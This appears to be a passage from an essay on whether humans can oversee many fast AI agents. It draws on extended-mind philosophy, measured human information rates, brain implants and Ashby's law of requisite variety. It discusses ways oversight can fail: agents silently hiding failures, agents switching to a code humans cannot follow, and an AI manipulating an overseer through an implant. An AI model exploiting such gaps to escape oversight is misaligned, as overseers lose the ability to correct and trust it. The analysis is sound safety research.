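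Some things, however, have no short description. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but far fewer strings that are much shorter, so fewer than one string in 500,000 can have a description at least 20 digits shorter than itself. Deutsch could fairly answer that a random string contains nothing to understand. A trained AI model isn't random, but its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody chose individually, and nobody knows how short a full explanation of one of its decisions could be.

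### Operating a process without understanding it

After 6,300 years of arithmetic, the person would have a fragment of a word and no idea what the text was about. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 by imagining someone who knows no Chinese in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules and returns good answers without understanding a word of them. Some of Searle's critics reply that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Even if they are right, the person in the room couldn't say whether an answer was rude or false.

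Deutsch distinguishes running a program from understanding, and he reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanations. So universal hardware isn't enough to support his conclusion. A laptop may be able to run a program that thinks, but it understands nothing until somebody writes and installs that program, and people can't install whatever program they like in their own brains. Deutsch also needs to claim that people are universal explainers, able to create and grasp any explanation.

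Deutsch tells Patel that this is a philosophical theory, which no experiment could prove wrong. He argues that anyone who says a problem is insoluble must explain why. Mathematicians have done this in one area, by proving that no general procedure can settle every mathematical question. Deutsch accepts the proof but denies that it limits understanding. If a law of physics contained a function that nobody could calculate, physicists could still write it down and study its properties, although they couldn't make all the predictions they wanted.

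This is a good reason not to declare a subject closed for ever, but it doesn't show that a particular person can get from what they know now to the explanation they need. Deutsch's own account of prehistory suggests how wide that gap can be. He thinks people had the mental capacity for science for hundreds of thousands of years but invented almost nothing, because their cultures punished new ideas. He also holds that nobody can imitate complex new behaviour without understanding what its parts are for, which is hard to reconcile with cassava cooks who gave custom as their reason.

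### People who don't learn

Patel objects that many people fail to understand things much simpler than quantum computing. He cites a survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, where people struggle to find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replies that a problem affecting so many people can't be a hardware fault. He compares these adults to a friend, Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Deutsch's relatives, forced to move to a foreign country, quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

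Patel then brings up identical twins adopted by different families. Their IQ scores have a correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would mean that each twin's score perfectly predicted the other's. That looks like an effect of inherited hardware. Deutsch suggests that the twins may share some unidentified trait that parents respond to without noticing. If the trait affected how well adults treated a four-year-old, for example, twins in separate homes could end up alike. Patel answers that every researcher would have to miss this trait even though it influenced one family after another. Deutsch's reply is weak by his own standard that a theory has to explain something, because he hasn't said what the trait is.

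The outcome of this argument hardly matters for an overseer. An engineer who must approve a change this week can't use an understanding that would take ten years and a different upbringing to acquire. Deutsch also uses "could" very broadly. He tells Patel that even an ape could have a fully human intellect if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. People could understand anything in roughly that sense, but this doesn't mean that any actual overseer will.

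### Otto's notebook

Deutsch's overseer uses tools to expand a mind. Some philosophers think ordinary tools already do this, because a tool that someone relies on in the right way is literally part of that person's mind. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in the imagination takes about a second. Rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, and players often do this just to find out whether the shape will fit. If the same rotation happened inside the head, everyone would call it thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to call it something else because it happens on a screen.

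Their main example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who carries a notebook everywhere and writes down whatever he learns. When Otto hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he reads in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes. Inga, who has a normal memory, remembers the address and goes too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she called it to mind.

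They don't count every useful object as part of a mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because of four features:

- It is always available, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it is relevant.
- He can get the information out of it easily.
- He automatically endorses what he reads there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers are less sure about the fourth, since people may pick up some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. They also deny that a slow connection disqualifies an aid. Inga's memory probably has much higher bandwidth than Otto's notebook, but they would still say a person had beliefs if her memory were poorly connected to the rest of her brain, as long as she could retrieve what she needed.

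Many people respond that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and learns the address when he looks. Clark replies in *Memento's Revenge* that nobody describes Inga as first believing that her memory holds the address and then consulting it. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that reading a page and remembering are very different processes. Human memory has regular quirks that a notebook lacks, such as retaining the first and last items of a list best. Clark answers that a notebook and a memory need only guide behaviour in the same way. Clark and Chalmers admit that the dispute is partly about how to use the word "belief".

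Their third condition is a problem for oversight however that dispute ends. Clark explains that a person should usually trust the information about as much as a clear memory, without scrutinising it, but an overseer's job is to scrutinise. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks confidently to the wrong place. The more fully an aid becomes part of someone's mind in this sense, the less likely they are to catch its errors.

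People can avoid some of this by testing an aid before they trust it, and again from time to time. This works better for a notebook than for an AI agent. Otto wrote the entries in his notebook himself and they don't change, but an agent may give new answers each time, which the user has had no chance to endorse.

### Aids in a contested space

The philosopher Kim Sterelny thinks the notebook was never safe to trust in this way. As Clark recounts it, the objection in Sterelny (2004), *Externalism, epistemic artefacts and the extended mind*, is that the parts of a body evolved together and depend on each other, so signals between them tend to become reliable. Notebooks, signs and other people's reports exist in a shared space where somebody may gain by tampering with them. People who use them need to be on guard, which takes mental work.

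Parsell (2005), in *The cognitive cost of extending an evolutionary mind into the environment*, gives an example from Sterelny. A young baboon sees an older one dig up a tuber and screams as if under attack. Its mother chases the older baboon away, and the young one gets the tuber. To see through a trick like this, an animal has to consider what another animal wants. Humans face the same problem when they check a job applicant's references or compare several websites. Parsell notes that this creates a conflict, because people must check an external aid to keep it reliable, but the aid counts as part of their mind only if they endorse it almost automatically.

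Parsell's solution is that people can guard against deception without paying attention. Brains may detect some deception as a by-product of how they process information, and people can also use external safeguards, such as a bank's fraud filter, which customers rarely think about until it blocks a payment. But anyone who relies on the filter trusts it as automatically as Otto trusts his notebook, so somebody else has to check the filter.

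Clark replies that people are often less guarded than Sterelny supposes. In experiments on change blindness, viewers miss large changes to a scene while attending to something else. Clark thinks this happens because people treat the scene in front of them as a reliable memory store, which saves effort and is usually safe. If Otto discovered that someone was altering his notebook and began checking every entry, the notebook would stop being part of his mind.

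This may rescue the extended mind thesis, but it makes the conflict with oversight explicit, because an aid stops being part of the mind as soon as its user starts supervising it. Clark also points out that stage magicians depend on the same unguarded habit. A later article by Sterelny (2010) treats aids in general as scaffolding that supports thought, and cases like Otto's as an extreme. This view is more useful for overseers, because a person can depend on scaffolding every day and still inspect it.

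### Language models as part of the mind

Clark has since applied these ideas to language models. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) discuss Digital Andy, a language model that looks up external philosophical material when it answers, and ask whether the model is itself an extended system. If it is, someone who relies on the model also relies on that material, which serves as the model's notebook. If the model accepts whatever it finds there and the user accepts whatever the model writes, a false entry could affect the user's decisions without anyone having examined it.

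Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, go much further and propose treating AI as part of the self. They argue that safety has to come from how person and machine regulate each other, because controlling the machine from outside will not be enough. They recognise the danger of "cognitive surrender", in which people hand over judgement without reflection, and they want designs that keep humans responsible for goals and values. One index they suggest for how closely a person and an AI system are coupled is the mutual information between their decisions, meaning how many bits one party's choices reveal about the other's. The problem with this index is that a person who copied every suggestion would score very high. They also suggest measuring how far people's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions, which would help to expose the copying, though disagreement alone doesn't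 show that the person's judgement is good.

### Who has to understand the result?

An engineer with 50 agents can produce a payment system that the engineer could never have written alone. The credit belongs to the engineer and the agents together, just as a ship's crew and its chart share the credit for fixing the ship's position. But the engineer may not understand the system. Someone who understands it can predict what will happen if a bank rejects a payment halfway through, and can recognise a wrong total without waiting for an alarm. Students can also have an answer without understanding it. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, warn that generative AI may reduce students' own mental activity by doing the work for them.

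To oversee AI agents, a person must understand the work themselves. Understanding spread across the person and the agents isn't enough, because the agents are what the person is supposed to oversee. If the agents have misread the goal, they and the engineer will build the wrong payment system, however efficiently they work together. The engineer's approval adds protection only if the engineer understands enough to recognize a reason to refuse.

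Those grounds don't have to include every line of code or the mathematics of encryption. The engineer has to know what the system is for and what customers could lose, and has to be able to tell whether the evidence would look different if money were going astray. Aids can collect that evidence, and an independent program can compare every payment with the bank's records, but someone still has to know what a mismatch means.

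## How much information can a person take in, decide on and give out?

An overseer who knows what a mismatch in the payment records means still has to read about it, decide what to do and tell the agents. Psychologists have been measuring how long such steps take since the early 1950s. In 1952 William Hick had people watch between two and ten lamps and press the matching key whenever one lit up. Each doubling of the number of lamps added one bit of information and about the same short delay, so people were gaining information at a steady rate. Later experiments put that rate at about five bits a second.

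*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a survey in the journal *Neuron*, brings together measurements like this from laboratories, typing studies and competitions. Zheng and Meister put information throughput, the rate at which a person turns information into correct choices, at about 10 bits per second for a wide range of activities. They estimate that the light-sensitive cells of a single eye can take in more than a billion bits per second.

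### Typists and memory champions

A fast typist copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, so each keystroke might seem to carry five or six bits. But English is predictable enough that a reader can often guess the next letter, and Shannon estimated in 1951 that a character carries only about one bit on average. Counting five characters to a word, the typist's throughput is

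2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, which they can't predict. This suggests that their speed depends on how fast they can process information, not only on how fast they can move their fingers.

Memory contests time how fast people take information in separately from how fast they give it out. In Speed Cards, contestants look through a shuffled deck and later recall the order of the cards. There are 52! possible orders, or about 2²²⁶, so memorising one means taking in about 226 bits. The holder of the 2018 world record studied the deck for 12.74 seconds, a rate of about 17.7 bits a second. Memorising a string of ones and zeros is slower. The record for five minutes' study is 1,467 digits, or 4.9 bits a second.

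People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded inspect it first. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. Solving the cube took only a little longer than inspecting it, which suggests that the hands do not give out information much more slowly than the eyes take it in.

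These are some of the figures in the survey:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, average of 17 languages | 39 |
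| Recognising drawings of objects | 30 to 50 |

The largest figure is about ten times the smallest, so "10 bits a second" is only a rough estimate. The high figure for reading matters most here, because overseers mostly read. It comes from eye movements. A reader's eyes rest on one spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and take in seven to nine letters, or 28 to 45 characters a second, which is 28 to 45 bits a second at one bit per character. This pace equals 340 to 540 words a minute, and most people read more slowly. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives 238 words a minute for adults reading non-fiction, or about 20 bits a second by the same arithmetic.

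The figure for speech is high because, as Zheng and Meister point out, it includes much of what a listener could have guessed from the rest of the conversation. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, had large language models predict each next word in a large collection of recorded English conversations, and counted only what the models couldn't predict. They estimated 13 bits a second. When counted in similar ways, typing, listening and ordinary reading all fall between about 10 and 20 bits a second.

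### What counts as information

Throughput only makes sense for a task with right and wrong answers. Zheng and Meister define it as

I = H(A) − H(A | C),

where H(A) is the uncertainty about what the person will do in the next second, and H(A | C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the task and everything that has happened so far. If a typist makes no mistakes, anyone holding the manuscript can predict every keystroke. The second term is then zero, and all the typist's uncertainty counts as information. If the typist hits keys at random, the manuscript is no help, the two terms are equal, and the throughput is zero. Yawns and slightly harder keystrokes don't count because they make no difference to the text.

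The measure therefore leaves out dancing, dreaming and nearly all of the work of deliberation. A judge who spends a month working out whether a defendant is guilty gives out at most one bit. The tasks in the table have clear answers, and people have practised them. Much of an overseer's work is more like the judge's, so 10 bits a second is an optimistic estimate of how fast overseers can give out decisions.

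The measure also leaves out what the listener already knows. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that a short sentence can convey a great deal when the speaker and listener share a language, a history and a situation, because it only has to point to what both already know. Xie and Alanwar compare words to entries in a codebook that a whole community maintains. But a study they cite found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that everyone else shared their own. How much a person can control with such short messages depends on the person or system that receives them.

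The figure of a billion bits a second also needs some caution, because it is the most that the eye's cones, the cells that provide colour vision, could carry. Zheng and Meister assume that a cone can signal about 100 levels of light and change about 20 times a second. This gives 270 bits a second for each cone and 1.6 billion for the six million in an eye. In practice, neighbouring cones often signal nearly the same thing, and the eye condenses their signals before passing them on. Zheng and Meister put the limit for the optic nerve at about 100 million bits a second. A study that Xie and Alanwar cite, based on recordings from guinea pigs, suggests 10 million for humans, which is still a million times what the typist uses.

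Discarding most of what reaches the eye is useful. A radiologist, for example, doesn't need to remember every grey dot on a scan. But people don't notice how much they discard. A whole scene seems sharp and colourful, although the eye sees detail and colour well only near the centre of gaze. Zheng and Meister suggest testing this by asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the table. An engineer facing a wall of screens may similarly feel they are watching them all.

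An engineer overseeing 50 AI agents will be watching them one at a time. At a party, people can follow any conversation they choose but not several at once, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. In The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister says people can change which 10 bits they pick out from one moment to the next. A driver looks at the mirror, then the speedometer, then the road, taking in something different from each. So the engineer can turn to any agent almost instantly, but the other 49 keep running unwatched in the meantime.

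### Objections to the number

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects that the survey leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". Sauerbrei and a colleague published a reply, "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second", in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025.

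In *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential*, Paradromics, a brain-implant company with an interest in the answer, calculates how much higher the rate might be. The calculation lets each of 14 major groups of joints take any of ten positions, ten times a second. Choosing one of ten positions takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so the total is 14 × 3.3 × 10, or about 465 bits a second. This overstates the information in the movement of those joints, because real joints can't jump to any position in a tenth of a second regardless of where they were before or what the other joints are doing. The objection still stands, though, because keeping one's balance does take a stream of quick corrections that nobody consciously chooses.

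Jiang explains how both sides can be right. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few choices a second, such as which face to turn next. Practised movements, the sense of touch and the cube's mechanism do the rest. Zheng and Meister count only the choices, while their critics also count what carries them out. The two sides agree about conscious tasks, where Sauerbrei calls the survey's argument "pretty airtight". Reading a report and deciding whether to believe it is a conscious task, so an overseer gains little from the speed of unconscious processes such as posture control.

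Other researchers doubt that the rate is constant. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) had 11 people use a joystick to follow a bar that moved from side to side on a screen, with four levels of predictability. People can follow a regular movement by anticipating it, so Lam and Zénon separated this anticipation from the corrections people made, about a quarter of a second late, when the bar moved unexpectedly. The rate for the corrections alone ranged from about 1 bit a second when the bar was most predictable to about 12 when it was least predictable.

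Lam and Zénon suggest that people put in effort where it improves their performance, and watching a predictable bar more closely barely improves it. Their experiment tested eleven people using joysticks, so it provides little evidence about office work. But if the same is true in offices, someone who supervises a reliable agent will take in far less than they could, which fits the lapses in attention that researchers have seen in people who monitor machines.

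The lowest estimate is for cognitive control, the ability to select what matters and set aside what conflicts with it. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) puts it at 3 to 4 bits a second, with an average of 3.45. The estimate comes from an experiment in which 30 people saw one, three or five arrows for between a quarter of a second and two seconds before the arrows were covered, and had to say which way most of them pointed. When all the arrows pointed the same way, about 96 per cent of answers were right even at the shortest exposure. When three pointed one way and two the other, accuracy was 56 per cent after a quarter of a second, hardly better than guessing, and 75 per cent after two seconds.

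This number isn't really comparable with the typist's rate, though it seems to be a third of it. Wu and colleagues assumed that people look at small groups of arrows until they find one in which every arrow points the same way, and they took the logarithm of the number of arrows a person could scan in a second. Their value of 3.45 corresponds to about 11 arrows. Each arrow points left or right, so 11 of them carry up to 11 bits, which is close to Zheng and Meister's figure. Wu and colleagues caution that they tested only one kind of visual decision, though they expect to find a similar limit elsewhere. Their experiment matters for oversight because it shows that conflicting evidence slows people down a great deal, even when it consists of only five arrows.

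### How much of the agents' output can one person read?

These disagreements matter less once the machines' output enters the comparison. Here is an illustrative example with round numbers. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours, without a break, covers

250 × 60 × 8 = 120,000 words.

In the same eight hours, 100 agents that each write 50 words a second produce

100 × 50 × 28,800 = 144,000,000 words.

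The reader sees 0.083 per cent of the output, so reading all of it would take 1,200 people. Skimming at 700 words a minute, which reduces comprehension, would raise the share to 0.23 per cent. If the true human rate were ten times higher than anyone has measured, the reader would still see less than 1 per cent.

The number of words a person has taken in also affects how much they can know as an overseer. Xie and Alanwar report that by age 20 a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words. The agents in the example would write that much in two hours to three working days. Developers train large language models on 1,000 to 100,000 times as many words as the 20-year-old has taken in.

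This assumes that all 144 million words, including working notes, need reading. If only one word in a thousand matters, 144,000 words remain, or a little over a day's reading. But someone or something has to find those words, and the reader can't check the selection by reading the rest.

Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, looks at the same problem in terms of the person's time. He defines leverage as the hours of human work an agent replaces, divided by the hours a person spends planning the task, answering the agent's questions and reviewing the result. If an agent replaces eight hours of human work, and its user spends 10 minutes on planning, 5 on questions and 15 on review, the leverage is 16.

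People can speed up the flow of information to or from an agent. Loosmore puts the limit on what a person can tell an agent at about 20 bits a second, roughly the speed of speech. An agent that remembers earlier projects needs less explanation, but the person still has to explain whatever is new about a task, so planning time never falls to zero. Loosmore expects much larger gains in the flow from agent to person, and thinks that a good dashboard can convey far more bits a second than prose. The survey gives little support for this. Its highest figure, for recognising objects, comes from a study in which people saw 16 drawings for half a second and most people could name two of the drawings. A dashboard is more likely to help by leaving out what the person doesn't need, so choosing what to leave out is very important.

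Loosmore also expects review time to shrink towards zero as automatic checks and other agents take over the reviewing. In the example, leverage would rise from 16 to 48 if the questions disappeared as well. As review time shrank, the person would know less about what the agent had done.

Agents dealing with each other have even less reason to keep to a human pace. In a demonstration that circulated in early 2025, two voice agents began a conversation in English, established that neither was human, and switched to a faster code that sounded like a modem. Xie and Alanwar call this a reasonable choice, since English suits listeners who take in about 10 bits a second. A person listening in would have been too slow to follow the whole conversation in English, but could have followed parts of it.

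### Musk's case for brain implants

Engineers might speed up communication between people and machines with a brain-computer interface, a device that records or stimulates activity in the nervous system and connects it to a computer, often through implanted electrodes. Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink develops such implants, said in 2018 that their long-term purpose was to let people be "symbiotic with AI". He argues that people think much faster than they can type or speak. If a direct connection could transmit thoughts at full speed, people could keep up with AI by joining it.

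*Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, by niplav, quotes an earlier version from a 2017 article by the writer Tim Urban. In it, Musk describes AI as a third layer of the mind, added to the limbic system, which deals with things like hunger, and the cortex, which does most of the thinking. People say that they are hungry, not that their limbic system is, and someone whose AI layer solved a problem would likewise feel that they had solved it themselves. The AI would then be part of the mind even more fully than Otto's notebook, and its user would be even less likely to check it.

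Zheng and Meister call the belief behind this argument the "Musk illusion". At 10 bits a second, a person could do any one of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, things in the next second. Because each is possible, people feel as though all of them are going on in their heads at once, but they carry them out one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second however many electrodes connected them, and that he could just as well use a telephone. Their evidence is that people who only have to look, such as the cube solvers, are no faster than people who have to type. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

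Zador's "may" is appropriate. Nobody knows what causes the limit, so it is hard to be sure that engineers can't get round it. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can make simple decisions, and the human prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain most involved in planning, has enough neurons for 5,000 fly brains. Zheng and Meister find no convincing explanation for why it doesn't do several things at once.

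Jiang points out that all existing measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so thought could run faster internally than they show, and only experiments can show how fast. Jiang doubts that it is orders of magnitude faster. Mammals' brains have grown several thousandfold in volume during evolution, but the timing of their electrical rhythms has changed little, perhaps because muscles have not become faster. A brain that evolved to control a body would have had little use for plans that ran thousands of times faster than the body could move.

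Implants so far have been too slow to test the limit. In 2021 researchers reported an implant that let a paralysed person write by imagining handwriting, at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second. In 2023 another team decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits a second. That is faster than the average of 51 words a minute in a typing study of 168,000 people, but far slower than a comfortable speaking pace of about 160. An overseer who can speak would therefore communicate faster by talking than by using either implant, though such devices are a great help to people who can't speak.

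### Reading a thought and getting permission

Jiang distinguishes how much brain activity an implant can record from how much of it a computer can interpret, and both from what the user means to express. A decoder may detect a word that the user is only reading silently, imagining or holding back, or preparations for an action that the user then cancels. The user therefore has to select and confirm a decoded thought before it can count as something they said. Jiang expects this step to become the bottleneck as the rest of the system gets faster, and better electrodes alone can't remove it.

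An overseer with an implant might be reading an agent's request to delete an old database. The request looks routine, and the overseer's brain starts preparing a yes. Then the overseer reads in the last line that the only backup is on the same machine, and decides to refuse. If the implant had acted on the first signs of a yes, it would have saved perhaps a second and lost the data. Waiting for the overseer to confirm would have been safe, but the implant would then have worked only as fast as the overseer could read and think.

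Software can save the user some effort by predicting what they want to say and offering it for approval, as a phone does with the next word. Jiang therefore expects real gains at first from bypassing damaged nerves, reducing errors and requiring fewer selections, but much smaller gains after that.

There are good reasons to build better implants that have nothing to do with keeping up with AI. Jiang notes that the relevant signals are faint and spread across the brain, so a device may need to record an enormous amount of data to recover even a few reliable bits a second. Zheng and Meister suggest that a blind person could instead have a computer describe the scene, and that a paralysed person could direct a robot with a few spoken words. Paradromics replies that hearing a description of the Grand Canyon is not like seeing it, and that people want to feel that they are moving their own arms.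 But the company concedes much of Zheng and Meister's case against the idea that implants will let people transcend their limits, observing that if the mind is so much slower than the body, input and output don't seem to be what holds people back.

### Could an implant help an overseer?

niplav collects the arguments on both sides. An implant might let people look up facts in the middle of a conversation, hold 11 items in mind instead of seven, or pass a complicated idea to a colleague without having to explain it. It might also let an overseer follow an AI system's reasoning as it happens and notice when the system begins to hide something. Some of these would help with the overseer's lack of knowledge as well as lack of speed. They are also the most speculative. Jiang argues that nobody could simply load a physical skill such as piano playing into a brain, because the skill depends on the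 particular hands and senses that learned it, but leaves open whether an implant could one day supply facts or concepts.

Against this, niplav argues that most proposals for "merging" with AI amount to faster interaction, which improves oversight only by a constant factor. If an implant makes people twice as good at supervising, the gain disappears once the AI system becomes twice as fast or twice as large. In the illustrative example, doubling the reader's speed would raise the share they see from 0.083 to 0.17 per cent, and adding another 100 agents would bring it back down. People building more powerful AI could also use the implants to work faster. And once a machine outperforms its human partner at most of the work, a company that removes the person may beat one that doesn't. niplav still came to see implants as perhaps 1.5 times as useful for AI safety as before, but continued to prefer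 other lines of research.

An implant could also make matters worse, because an AI system that could stimulate an overseer's brain might be able to manipulate them directly. As niplav points out, people have long experience of others trying to persuade them with words, but nothing has prepared the brain for interference with its cells. Limiting the implant to recording would remove that danger, although the system might still learn more about how to persuade its user. With such an implant, the overseer could give instructions faster but would still have to read the agents' work by eye.

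## How much can be controlled through a narrow channel?

Even if people never take in or give out information any faster, they may still be able to control things far larger than they can read about. A ship's officers steer thousands of tonnes of steel by sending very little. In an exercise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956), a telegraph from the bridge can order the engine room to one of nine speeds every five seconds, and the wheel can set one of fifty rudder positions every second. Together they carry at most

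(log₂ 9)/5 + log₂ 50 ≈ 6.3 bits/s,

which is less than a fast typist produces. W. Ross Ashby was a psychiatrist and one of the pioneers of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He tells readers that these controls are normally enough, and asks them to work out how much trouble gusts, traffic and shoals can cause. The answer is no more than about 6.3 bits a second, because of a rule that he called the law of requisite variety.

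### The law of requisite variety

Ashby uses "variety" to mean the number of distinct possibilities, or the logarithm of that number. The law is that a regulator needs as many distinct responses as there are disturbances it must cancel. He derives it from a game with a table of outcomes. One player picks a row, which represents a disturbance. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, which represents a response. The outcome is the entry where they meet, and the regulator tries to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in a column, so different disturbances lead to different outcomes if the response is the same.

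Suppose there are 1,024 disturbances and 8 responses. Any outcome the regulator wants appears at most once in each column, so at most 8 disturbances can end in it. However cleverly the regulator plays, the 1,024 disturbances must lead to at least 1,024/8 = 128 different outcomes. Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses),

or 10 − 3 = 7 bits. To bring the minimum down, the regulator needs more responses.

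No invention can overturn this limit, because it follows from how entries can fit into a table. But the assumption may not hold in a real situation, so Ashby also considers tables in which up to *k* disturbances lead to the same outcome under a single response. This lowers the minimum by a further log₂ *k* bits. If *k* is 16, the 128 outcomes become 8. A tortoise's shell works this way because many different bites leave the animal unhurt, whereas a fencer without armour has to parry every thrust. Engineers can protect a database similarly by letting an agent change only a test copy, so that thousands of different mistakes leave the real data unchanged.

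People also seldom need to force a single outcome. If all 128 remaining outcomes are acceptable, 3 bits of response were enough. This weakens a claim in *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in companies. *The CASE Framework* argues that the variety of agents' behaviour multiplies with the number of agents and tools while a person's stays fixed, so unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". The law supports this only for behaviour that somebody has to correct. If agents could write the same function in a million ways that all worked, nobody would need a million responses. How fast the harmful part of the variety grows depends on the agents, and the law doesn't determine it.

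The regulator must also find out which disturbance has occurred. An overseer with eight controls and one on/off warning light can use at most two responses, so at least 512 outcomes remain. In general, Ashby writes, a regulator's capacity to regulate can't exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a similar limit for physical systems. Each bit of information that a controller gathers about a system lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than it could have removed without that information. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, apply these ideas to AI agents and advise engineers to make sure the communication link is adequate before trying to improve the control policy.

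### Spending a few bits on a regulator

Ashby calculated from the law that Hitler's control over Germany, which people called total, amounted to "just 1 man-power" of regulation. Three chapters later, he explained that one person can get much more regulation done by choosing a regulator and leaving the correcting to it, which he called amplifying regulation.

In one of his examples, hundreds of changes a second in the mains voltage disturb a person's electrical apparatus. No one could correct these by hand, but the owner has a catalogue that offers a television set, a mains stabiliser and a frequency changer. Choosing one of the three takes about 1.6 bits, and if the owner chooses the stabiliser, it will keep correcting the voltage for as long as it lasts.

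Another example is a water bath whose temperature needs correcting 100 times a day. Each correction is up or down, which is one bit, so a year of corrections takes 36,500 bits. If someone can build a thermostat with 1,000 bits of design choices, they get about 36 times as many bits of correction each year as they put into the design. A person who makes choices at 10 bits a second could supply those 36,500 bits in about an hour, so the thermostat's main benefit is that nobody has to stay by the bath all year to make the corrections.

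The extra correction must come from another source, such as a machine. Ashby imagines twenty men who must keep 2,000 rooms at a steady temperature and humidity. They can't adjust every room by hand, but they may be able to maintain 2,000 air conditioners. Each conditioner gets its information directly from its room, not through the men. The law still applies to the conditioner, which needs enough different responses to handle changes in the weather. Ashby compares the men to a crane driver, who moves a lever while an engine does the lifting.

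The person still sets the target. Ashby shows that if a regulator can hold any outcome it is told to hold, whoever chooses the outcome completely controls it, whatever the disturbances. This is probably the best formal support for the argument from tools. The engineer needs only enough bandwidth to say what the agents should achieve, and the agents handle the disturbances.

Chin and colleagues define control as setting and achieving goals. By this definition, someone can be in control at one level and not at the level below. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without controlling each sheep, and a delivery company can get its parcels delivered without deciding how a driver takes each bend. Chin and colleagues also say that control requires a way to sense and respond, enough variety of responses to deal with disturbances, and helpers whose goals are sufficiently aligned with those of the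 person in charge.

A thermostat easily meets the last condition because it has no other goals. A driver has other goals, and Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off. A driver who may choose the route can get around a closed road, but can also use the van for private errands. Rules against errands may also prevent some detours. An overseer who delegates more to a capable agent faces the same trade-off, and needs to know more about the agent's aims than the owner of a water bath needs to know about its thermostat.

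### Choosing well

Choosing the stabiliser took only 1.6 bits because someone had already designed it and the owner knew what the three items did. An owner who picked at random would get it one time in three. To do better, the owner has to know that the trouble is in the voltage and not the frequency, and that the device can cope with the changes that occur, including rare ones. *The CASE Framework* requires oversight to have enough capacity for the busiest moment, not for the average load. Chin and colleagues add that a system may not do everything it is capable of. For example, a heater powerful enough for a blizzard will still let the room get cold if somebody has set it never to run at full power.

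Tests can provide some of this knowledge. In "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, Ashby points out that when a system changes smoothly, a sample of its behaviour is a good guide to the rest. Someone who has tried a thermostat at 5, 15 and 25 degrees has good reason to trust it at 18. Chess is different, because moving a rook one square can abruptly change the value of a position. Software is often closer to chess, since a command that clears a temporary folder may differ by one character from a command that wipes the disk. A thousand successful tests are therefore weaker evidence about a coding agent than about a thermostat.

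A regulator that works well also keeps people from noticing the disturbances it corrects. Ashby observes that people in a room with a good air conditioner and the blinds down can't tell whether it is hot outside. They also can't tell when the machine is close to its limit, unless it has a separate gauge that they know how to read. An engineer whose agents fix every failure without reporting it may not learn that failures are becoming more frequent until the agents can no longer fix them.

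### Human feedback as a channel

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats the people who rate language models' answers during training as a channel of limited capacity. What they really want has to become a judgement in their minds, and they then have to express the judgement as a rating or a choice. Either step can lose information. Cao derives a minimum for the risk, which is the average loss when a system acts on the feedback:

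risk ≥ (ε + Δ)(1 − (C + log 2)/log M),

or zero if the second bracket is negative. The symbols mean the following:

- M is the number of different things the person might want, which Cao calls targets. They have to be far enough apart that an action can't suit two of them.
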